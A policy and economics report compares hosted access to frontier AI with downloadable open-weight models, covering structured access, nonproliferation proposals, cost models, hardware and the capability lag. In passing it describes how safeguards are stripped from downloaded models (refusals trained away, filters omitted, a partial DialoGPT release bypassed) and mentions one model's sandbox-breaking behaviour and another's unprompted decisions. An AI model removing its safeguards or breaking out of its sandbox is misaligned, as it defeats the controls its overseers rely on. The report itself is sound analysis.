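# Open-weight models as competition for hosted access to frontier AI

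## What hosted access and open weights are, and the question between them

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, run and modify. They compete with hosted access, in which a developer keeps a model on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to it. The competition matters for security as well as business. Some proposals for limiting the spread of dangerous AI capability would have states and firms use the strongest models on a secure host's servers instead of holding their own copies. A state or firm that dislikes those terms can download a capable open-weight model, often a Chinese one.

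A user who downloads an open-weight model gets a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights.

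Developers and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Özcan and colleagues avoid the phrase because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), a Chinese state media article, also says that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. The missing parts matter less for security than for science, because the weights alone are enough to use and change a model.

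Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a survey of Chinese releases by the Vietnamese business site CafeF, the download is about 1.56 terabytes and running the model requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. Few people could run that at home, but a ministry, a university or a mid-sized company could buy or rent the server.

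### Three ways to use a model

| Way of using the model | Who runs it | Who sees the requests | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer, or a cloud company under contract to it | Whoever runs it | The developer, its cloud partner, or a government with power over either |
| A third-party host | A company that has downloaded the weights | That company | That company or its government, though the user can take the same model elsewhere |
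| One's own machines | The user | Nobody else | Nobody at a distance |

Closed models are available only through the developer's service, while open-weight models are available in all three ways, often one after another. For example, Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro only as a service from 23 October until it released the weights on 4 November.

Licences blur the middle row, because some hosts still need the developer's permission. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, and its terms let anyone retrain the model and use it commercially. But a company that wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot likewise asks very large operators to sign an agreement. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which is short and permissive and sets no such condition.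 In October it also gave away the software it uses to run its own models efficiently, which helps competitors serve its model. In their review of open releases, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) expect hosting companies to adopt the software quickly and either lower their prices or earn higher margins.

### What a host can do

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for keeping a model on a server. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

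A cloud host can monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules, cap the number of requests, give different users different levels of access, and change its rules as it learns. It can also remove a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Two products of the American developer Anthropic illustrate these powers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block high-risk cybersecurity requests, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research. An older Anthropic model answers those requests instead. Mythos is available without those restrictions to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos use for 30 days for safety monitoring, according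 to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A host can also loosen the safeguards on its server. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic's own judgement is that the protection is as robust as before. Even so, a host that finds it has been refusing too many or too few requests can correct the error for all its customers. It can also withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

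A host's control over its model is incomplete. Shevlane noted that a user can train a new model on the outputs of a hosted one, a technique called distillation, and suggested quotas on requests as a partial defence. Thieves or disloyal employees can also take the weights, which removes most of the difference between the host and a developer that publishes its weights.

### Why publication is final

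A developer that has published weights cannot see what people ask the model or refuse their requests. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Shevlane gives two reasons why sharing a model as information is hard to control: whoever shares it cannot take it back, and recipients pass it on. Being unable to take a model back is serious because developers are bad at forecasting their models' effects, and because those effects depend on things that change after release, such as what other tools exist.

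Safeguards are also easier to remove once a model can be downloaded. Filters that run alongside a model on a server are separate programs, and people who download the model need not install them. Refusals trained into the weights are included in the download, but Özcan and colleagues report that people can train them away at little cost, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyberattack requests, the highest rate it has measured among open models, but that figure is for the model as released, before users modify it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade military use.

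Shevlane describes an attempt to publish only part of a model. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users then either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had full use of the model. He argues that there is no point at which a user has enough "how to" information to do good things with it but not bad ones. He also lists technical methods for protecting a model that runs on the user's own hardware, including encrypted weights that work only with a secret key and networks that break if someone retrains them. He calls this an uphill struggle, and none of the methods lets the developer see what the user is doing.

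### From structured access to nonproliferation

Shevlane was concerned with ordinary misuse. His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released only to approved users in 2020, partly because it feared that an open release would help people mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it judged case by case. Shevlane compared this with laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for pathogens.

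Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands. He replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the access rules, and that a central body could host models for many developers. He added that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. This is a fair answer to a critic worried about companies, but it is less reassuring to a government. One of Shevlane's examples of the good that structured access could do is refusing AI to governments that would use it for political repression, so a state that relies on a host has to trust the host's judgment of it.

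In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang applied the idea to national security. Their chapter on nonproliferation proposes three ways to keep catastrophic capability from "rogue actors", above all terrorists: tracking AI chips, protecting weights and research from theft, and putting safeguards on publicly available models. They liken weights to a bioweapon recipe, which is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. They therefore propose an international red line against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Legitimate researchers would still get access to such capabilities through know-your-customer checks, in which a host verifies who they are and why they need access, and can revoke the access of anyone who tries to misuse it.

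However, *Superintelligence Strategy* does not ask states in general to give up weights. It considers it implausible to secure weights against the most capable nation-states, and sees public release as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. For weights that could be turned into weapons, it rejects both open release to everyone and a monopoly for one state, and favours possession by several "responsible states". It does not expect nonproliferation to last, but argues that it buys time for societies to make themselves harder to hurt.

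A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic put restricted hosting into practice. It declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They use the model through Anthropic's own service or one of three large clouds, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026).

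Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The expansion adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have models of this class and could release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start begins to run out in December 2026. Glasswing gives defenders time to patch, but Anthropic did not present it as a way to keep the capability scarce permanently.

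### Use without possession

These pieces suggest a bargain for states, although neither Shevlane nor *Superintelligence Strategy* sets it out. A host, which might be a company, a government or a group of governments, would run the strongest models and let other states use them for research, public services or cyberdefence. In exchange, those states would promise not to hold weights of comparable power, or would not need them. Such an arrangement is a hosted-access regime. Each state would get a better model than it could build, but it would give up the privacy of its requests and could not be sure the service would continue.

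Open weights compete with hosted access and have political appeal. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) presents them as a way for developing countries to get frontier capability cheaply, and notes that users with strict privacy needs can run a model on their own servers. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and is promoting Chinese products, but governments elsewhere ask for something similar. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power essential for the Global South. Mistral markets self-hosting to Europeans as a form of sovereignty.

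The main open-weight families in late 2026 are these:

- DeepSeek's current model, V4.1 Flash, has 552 billion parameters, of which only 16 billion work at any one step, and this helps to keep it cheap to run.
- Qwen comes from Alibaba, which said in August that it would publish its large Qwen3.8-Max but, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, sells the newer Qwen4-Max Preview only by subscription.
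- Kimi is Moonshot's family, and People's Daily Online describes K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world by parameter count.
- GLM comes from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose access to American technology the US government restricts.
- Among American developers, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models together with most of their training data, and the start-up Reflection has released Beam 1.0, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American model under a permissive licence.
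- Mistral Large 4 is the chief European entry and, by Mistral's own account, leads Western open-weight models on one widely used index while trailing Chinese ones.

The best closed models remain ahead of all of these, so a host does have something to sell.

### Winning use and winning restraint

Whether a host can win users depends on how its service compares with a downloadable model in quality, price, privacy and reliability. Market shares and surveys can provide partial evidence.

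Customers who rent access to a hosted model can also hold capable weights. A health ministry could do all its daily work on Fable and keep a copy of Kimi on a disk in case the service stopped. Glasswing's partners could do the same, because Anthropic's published conditions concern security and do not address what other models a partner may keep. No responsible host would accept the terrorists that *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly discusses as customers, so a better service would not change what they download. A host's success would reduce the number of people holding dangerous weights only if its customers promised not to hold them and let someone check, or if developers stopped publishing them.

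## What a user compares when choosing between renting and holding a model

A state or firm that can download a capable model will pay for hosted access only if the hosted model is worth more to it than the extra money, risk and inconvenience of renting. Economists call this kind of requirement a participation condition. It is the inequality that must hold for someone to accept an offer instead of taking their outside option, which here is an open-weight model. Over a single year, the user rents if

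V > (P − C) + qL + M − R

The table defines the letters and gives invented values for two hypothetical users, a national cyber agency and a ministry that mainly translates documents. The values are in millions of dollars a year, except for q, which is a probability.

| Term | Meaning | Cyber agency | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Extra value of the hosted model's better work | 10 | 0.5 |
| P | Price of hosted access | 4 | 2 |
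| C | Cost of running the held model | 3 | 0.5 |
| q | Chance of a cut-off during the year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L | Loss if a cut-off happens | 20 | 2 |
| M | Cost of monitoring and refusals | 2 | 1 |
| R | Risks of the open-weight model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C and R have minus signs because a user who rents avoids both. qL is an expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing 20 million counts as 2 million. L covers everything the user loses in a year when access is cut off, including the work the hosted model would have done.

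M includes staff time, for example when an analyst has to reword a legitimate request that a filter blocked. It also includes exposure, since a host that monitors requests can see which systems a cyber agency is worried about. R covers doubts about where a model came from and what its developer put into it, political censorship in its answers, and the lack of a supplier to call when something breaks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an unreviewed article on countries that depend on foreign AI, adds Moonshot's own warning that its Kimi K3 may take unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

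### The cyber agency and the ministry

For the agency, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 + 20q + 2 − 0.5, or 2.5 + 20q, in millions. At q = 0.1, this is 4.5 million. The hosted model's extra value is 10 million, so the agency rents and is 5.5 million better off than it would be holding a model. Each 0.1 increase in q reduces that advantage by 2 million. The two sides are equal at q = 0.375, which means a cut-off about every two and a half to three years. At higher values of q, the agency is better off holding a model.

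The switching point depends heavily on V. If a better open-weight model lowers V to 5 million, the agency switches at q = 0.125. If V falls below 2.5 million, the agency holds a model even if the host can guarantee that service will never stop. A host can therefore lose a customer when someone else publishes stronger weights, even if its own service hasn't changed.

The ministry, by contrast, has routine documents that an ordinary model translates well, so the best model is worth only 0.5 million more to it. Renting costs it 1.5 million more than holding, and adding the other terms brings the right-hand side to 2.2 million. A perfectly reliable host would reduce that total by only 0.2 million. At q = 0.1, the host would have to cut its price from 2 million to less than 0.3 million for the ministry to choose renting.

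Many real organisations do both kinds of work. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much cyberdefence work, including sorting through logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. An agency like the hypothetical one might rent a hosted model to hunt for unknown flaws and run the rest on an open-weight model. The condition applies to each job separately, so a host can keep an organisation's hardest work but lose most of the volume.

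The product qL also understates the expected loss if cut-offs tend to come when the user most needs the service. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis in which a cut-off would cost the agency 110 million, and that in other years it would cost 10 million. The average is still 20 million. If q is 0.1 every year, the expected loss is still 2 million. But if q is 0.5 in a crisis and about 0.056 otherwise, its average is still 0.1, but the expected loss rises to 6 million. Renting is still the better choice for the agency, but its advantage shrinks from 5.5 million to 1.5 million.

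Governments have spent heavily to avoid this kind of dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States. An ally's assurance lowers q, but evidently not always enough to make dependence acceptable.

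### What buyers pay for closed and open models

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token, a piece of text usually no longer than a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models' input prices on OpenRouter with their scores on a composite index of eight tests. Among 152 models, open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score, after adjusting for model age and developer. In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimated the difference at about 90%.

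The gap exists largely because third-party hosts of the same open weights compete on price. By December 2025 OpenRouter listed 90 companies that ran models for others, up from 27 a year earlier, and more than 20 of them served some of the same open models. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, hosts changed the price of open models in 10.5% of weeks, against 0.9% for closed models. A closed developer usually keeps a model at its launch price for as long as it sells it and charges about the same for its successor, so customers get a better model for their money with each release but rarely pay less for the old one.

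Third-party hosts also change the participation condition. If a user's secrecy rules allow such a host to see its requests, C is the cost of running the model or of renting it from the host, whichever is lower.

Demirer and colleagues also show that the ministry in the example is realistic. Users who translated text chose the least capable models of any category, with an average score of 0.32, while the models programmers chose averaged 0.51. Translation users paid $0.17 per million input tokens, and people doing search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. Nine-tenths of all tokens went through models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Low prices do not always mean unimportant work, since legal users paid only $0.16.

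Closed models kept far more business in 2025 than price and test scores alone can explain. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens while costing six times as much as open models on average. They estimated that switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on tests would have saved OpenRouter users $104 million to $146 million in 2025. Extended to the whole market for this kind of access, the estimated saving was $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

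That large figure is best read as an estimate of everything that prices and test scores leave out. Nagle and Yue name switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons for paying more, and say that their data cannot separate them. In the participation condition, these buyers may see a higher V than the tests show, or a higher R. Some may not have looked at the alternatives. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond its data, since OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, mainly for start-ups and app developers. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* shows open-weight models ahead in use in a later snapshot of the same marketplace, so the preference for closed models may have been weaker or briefer than it looked in 2025.

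Some evidence suggests that users are loyal to a developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues observed that use of its predecessor fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models barely changed. Such customers compare a new release with the model they already use, and may never work out what an open-weight model would cost them.

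It is less clear how many users a host would gain by cutting its prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, compares price and usage across models and describes demand as only weakly sensitive to price. It concludes that closed models win high-value tasks and open models win high-volume, lower-value ones. But comparing different models understates the effect of price, because better models both cost more and attract more users. In Demirer and colleagues' data on open models, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% less use across different models, but 1.08% less across hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate of the drop in use is 1.11%.

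Even that estimate covers only users moving between hosts that serve identical open weights, and some of that movement was automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send a request to a cheaper host. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many customers a closed host would win back from open-weight models by lowering its price. An ordinary discount would not change the invented ministry's choice.

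*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) provides more indirect evidence. It examines US government bond yields in the 15 trading days before and after 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead firms to borrow to build their own computing clusters, which would be consistent with holding a model requiring capital up front. He also considers other explanations, including changed beliefs about who will profit from AI and coincidences of timing. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the prevailing trend. The study does not measure model prices, so it offers little help to a user choosing between renting and holding.

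### The hardware a held model needs

The largest open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as does the later K3.1 Pro. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They have to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The H200, a common Nvidia accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require ten of them.

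The 1.56-terabyte download is larger than that, partly because the format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of parameters, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. The full file needs twelve H200s. Eight accelerators are enough only if they are newer ones with 288 gigabytes each, about 2.3 terabytes in total.

Hardware with barely enough memory to load a model can do little work with it, because each conversation also needs memory, and longer texts need more. Lambda, another cloud company, runs Kimi K3 on two machines with eight accelerators each and limits a conversation to 49,152 tokens, though the model can accept about a million. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators or more. A user who only wants a few people to consult the model could manage with far fewer, but a ministry whose staff all use it at once could not.

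Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for each token, but not the memory needed for the model. The model contains 896 sub-networks called experts, and a routing step selects 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the number of parameters used for each token at 104 billion, just under 4% of the total. The chips therefore do roughly as much arithmetic as for a model with 104 billion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters must stay in memory.

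A host that pools many customers can run a large mixture-of-experts model more cheaply per token than most of those customers could on their own. A single person's request leaves most of the expensive memory idle at any given moment. When thousands of people send requests together, their tokens use many different experts, so the same hardware produces far more text.

The amount of hardware needed to hold the strongest open model also rose quickly in 2026. According to the consultancy Lushbinary, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 12 June. Its weights would fit on four H200s at 4 bits. Kimi K3's weights, released on 27 July, need at least ten. A user who had bought machines for K2.7 Code could have kept running it, but would have needed to buy more to run K3.

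Smaller models avoid most of this expense. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up 276 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Two H200s would barely hold them, while four would leave enough memory to process requests. A 30-billion-parameter model takes 15 gigabytes at the same precision and fits easily on one accelerator. If the ministry can translate its documents with a model of that size, its hardware is cheap and most of its running cost is staff.

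### How much use pays for the hardware

A user who rents accelerators pays the same amount whether they are busy or idle, while a user of a hosted service pays for each token. Running the model is cheaper only above a certain monthly volume. Rental prices and speeds vary with the contract, the chips and the software, so the inputs to the following calculation are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to replace:

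- The user rents 16 accelerators at $4 an hour each. With 730 hours in a month, that is $46,720.
- Engineers to run and secure the system cost $50,000 a month.
- The system can process 20,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, or about 52.6 billion a month if it never rests.
- A frontier service charges an average of $8 per million tokens. A third-party host charges $1 for the open-weight model, a discount close to the 87% that Demirer and colleagues estimated.

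The break-even volume is the monthly cost divided by the price per token.

| Alternative | Break-even, hardware only | Break-even, hardware and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier service at $8 per million | 5.8 billion tokens a month | 12.1 billion tokens a month |
| Third-party host at $1 per million | 46.7 billion tokens a month | 96.7 billion tokens a month |

A large organisation could reach the volume in the first row. If each employee used a million tokens on each of 22 working days, about 550 employees would generate 12.1 billion tokens a month. At that volume, moving them off the frontier service would begin to save money, but they would be using a weaker model and the organisation would lose V.

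The third-party host is much harder to beat on cost. With staff costs included, the user would have to process almost twice as many tokens as the machines can handle to break even. Even without staff costs, the machines would have to be 89% busy day and night. Spreading the same staff over more machines lowers the cost per token, but on these assumptions the user would need 16 such systems (256 accelerators), each 95% busy, to bring it just below $1 per million tokens.

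Idle time is the main reason. An office that works 40 of the week's 168 hours uses its machines 24% of the time. If it ran them at full speed during those hours, each million tokens would cost about $7.70, just under the assumed frontier price. At half speed, the cost would double to about $15.50. A third-party host has customers in other time zones, so it can keep its machines busy overnight.

Few users will hold a very large model to save money. Those who hold one will mostly be paying for privacy, control or protection against being cut off. Users who care only about price will rent access to an open-weight model from a third-party host. The Little Tech Association, an American start-up lobby that favours open weights, also expects most people to use the largest open models through such hosts. In a July 2026 letter that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, it notes that hosts can check who their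 customers are, keep logs and limit use.

The assumed prices also give a rough check on the cyber agency's invented running cost of 3 million. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would cost $2.2 million a year at $4 an hour each, and engineers at $50,000 a month would add $0.6 million.

### The bill for a country

A government that wants to run models for its ministries, hospitals and power grid needs much more than one cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a state without frontier developers could buy:

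| What the state buys | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run models | Domestically controlled machines that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to foreign models |
| Control of data | National authority over training and operational data, with legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign visibility into sensitive data |
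| National models | Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Market neglect of local needs |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests of models, and people able to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the technology |

These are order-of-magnitude figures drawn from other people's reports, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that their cost figures are uncertain. Even so, a middle-sized state can clearly afford to run other people's models but not to keep up with their developers in training new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the usual unit for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer behind much of Britain's public AI capacity,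 draws about 5 megawatts.

Several small states could share the machines, as Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. Pooling would divide the purchase price and reduce idle time, since one country's hospitals could use capacity that another's ministries left free. But a shared cluster depends on an agreement between governments, so a state that does not own the building could still be cut off, though the risk is smaller than with a foreign developer.

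For most states, C includes a large initial payment that the yearly figures in the example don't show. A state that has already built national capacity for other reasons can add another open-weight model cheaply, but a state with no machines has to pay the full initial cost. A host is therefore more likely to win the second state as a customer, at least until that state builds its own capacity.

### Renting with a fallback

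A user can also rent one model and hold another. Suppose the cyber agency rents the hosted model and keeps an open-weight model as a fallback, which costs 1 million a year and reduces the loss in a cut-off from 20 million to 8 million. Some loss remains because the fallback is weaker and switching to it takes time. The right-hand side of the agency's condition becomes 3.5 + 8q, so the agency prefers renting with the fallback to relying on a held model alone until q reaches 0.81, compared with 0.375 without the fallback.

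| Chance of a cut-off (q) | Gain from renting alone | Gain from renting with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The gains are in millions of dollars a year, compared with relying only on a held model. The fallback wastes money when cut-offs are very unlikely and starts to pay for itself at about q = 0.083. At q = 0.5, the host would lose the agency as a customer if the agency had no fallback. Open weights therefore compete with a host, but they also protect its customers against being cut off.

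Storing a copy of the weights costs almost nothing, but the copy gives little protection without machines to run it. The agency could try to rent accelerators after a cut-off, but every other customer who had been cut off would be looking for them too, and the cloud companies might also be subject to the government that ordered the cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store weights locally, keep enough capacity to serve them, and practise switching over. Besides the open-weight fallback, they recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries. They report that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells American national-security agencies to draw models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems.

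The agency could use its reserved machines every day for log analysis and code review, and pause those jobs in an emergency to make room for urgent work. Much of the spending on the fallback would then replace what the agency already spends on routine work, and staff would already know how to use the model when an emergency came.

Few firms seem to have prepared in this way by mid-2025. In Demirer and colleagues' data on companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, just over half used only one model in any given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among several models. The data do not cover weights that firms kept on their own machines, and they predate the American order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

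The fallback makes renting more attractive, but it may consist of the same weights that the designers of a hosted-access regime would want the customer to give up. Banning the fallback would reduce the agency's gain at q = 0.3 from 4.1 million to 1.5 million, and the host would have to make up the difference with a lower price, a better service or a firmer guarantee. At q = 0.5, the ban would lead the agency to reject renting and use the open-weight model for everything.

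The regime could make the promise less costly by forbidding only weights above some level of dangerous capability and letting its customers keep weaker ones. If a permitted fallback cost the agency 0.5 million a year and cut its loss from 20 million to 14 million, the agency would keep renting up to q = 0.5.

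## How far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones

The extra value of a hosted model to a user depends partly on the capability gap between the best hosted model and the best open-weight one. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on a general index of ability. Estimates from autumn 2026 of the gap in cyberattack skills range from about four to seven months. These figures don't measure how much the better model would help with a particular job.

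### Points and months

Researchers measure the gap either as the difference in test scores on one date or as the time since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 337. The gap in time was 93 days, measured from when the earlier Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level.

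The time lag and the score gap can move in opposite directions, because the score gap also depends on how fast closed models improve. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models are six months behind, so the score gap is six points. If closed models speed up to three points a month and open-weight models settle at four months behind, the lag shrinks by a third but the score gap doubles to 12 points.

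Between 2024 and 2025, open models seem to have almost caught up with closed ones on benchmark scores while falling further behind in time. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports estimates by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, of the average score gap across leading benchmarks. The gap fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August 2024, and almost to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. It later widened to 3.3 points. By Raschka's count, which uses different tests, the lag grew from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in the summer of 2024, to 130 days for R1.

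The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka uses the day a developer publishes the weights, which puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on that day. Moonshot had already been selling the model as a service for 12 days, so using that launch date would give 52 days. The later date is the right one for anyone concerned about who can have a copy of the model. After that date, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

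### General capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

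For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, it repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

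That rule is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month estimate is therefore near the low end of what the same data support.

Epoch's table also shows how a single release affects the two measures. On 22 April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the difference rose to 7.8 points, while Kimi K2.6's lag in time grew by only one day.

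Later estimates are mostly similar. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would eventually catch up. However, METR's own estimate of the doubling time for AI in software engineering was about 4.2 months, which would leave little difference between the two rates.

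Predictions that the gap will soon close have a poor record so far. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days on a related index from the same company.

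Open-weight models lag further behind in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes a September 2026 test of questions about photographs of furniture assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag would be about 36 percentage points if progress was steady.

### Cyber capability up to July 2026

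Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, appeared in July 2026. It covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering, web exploitation or cryptography. The easiest suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight usually need an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

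AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

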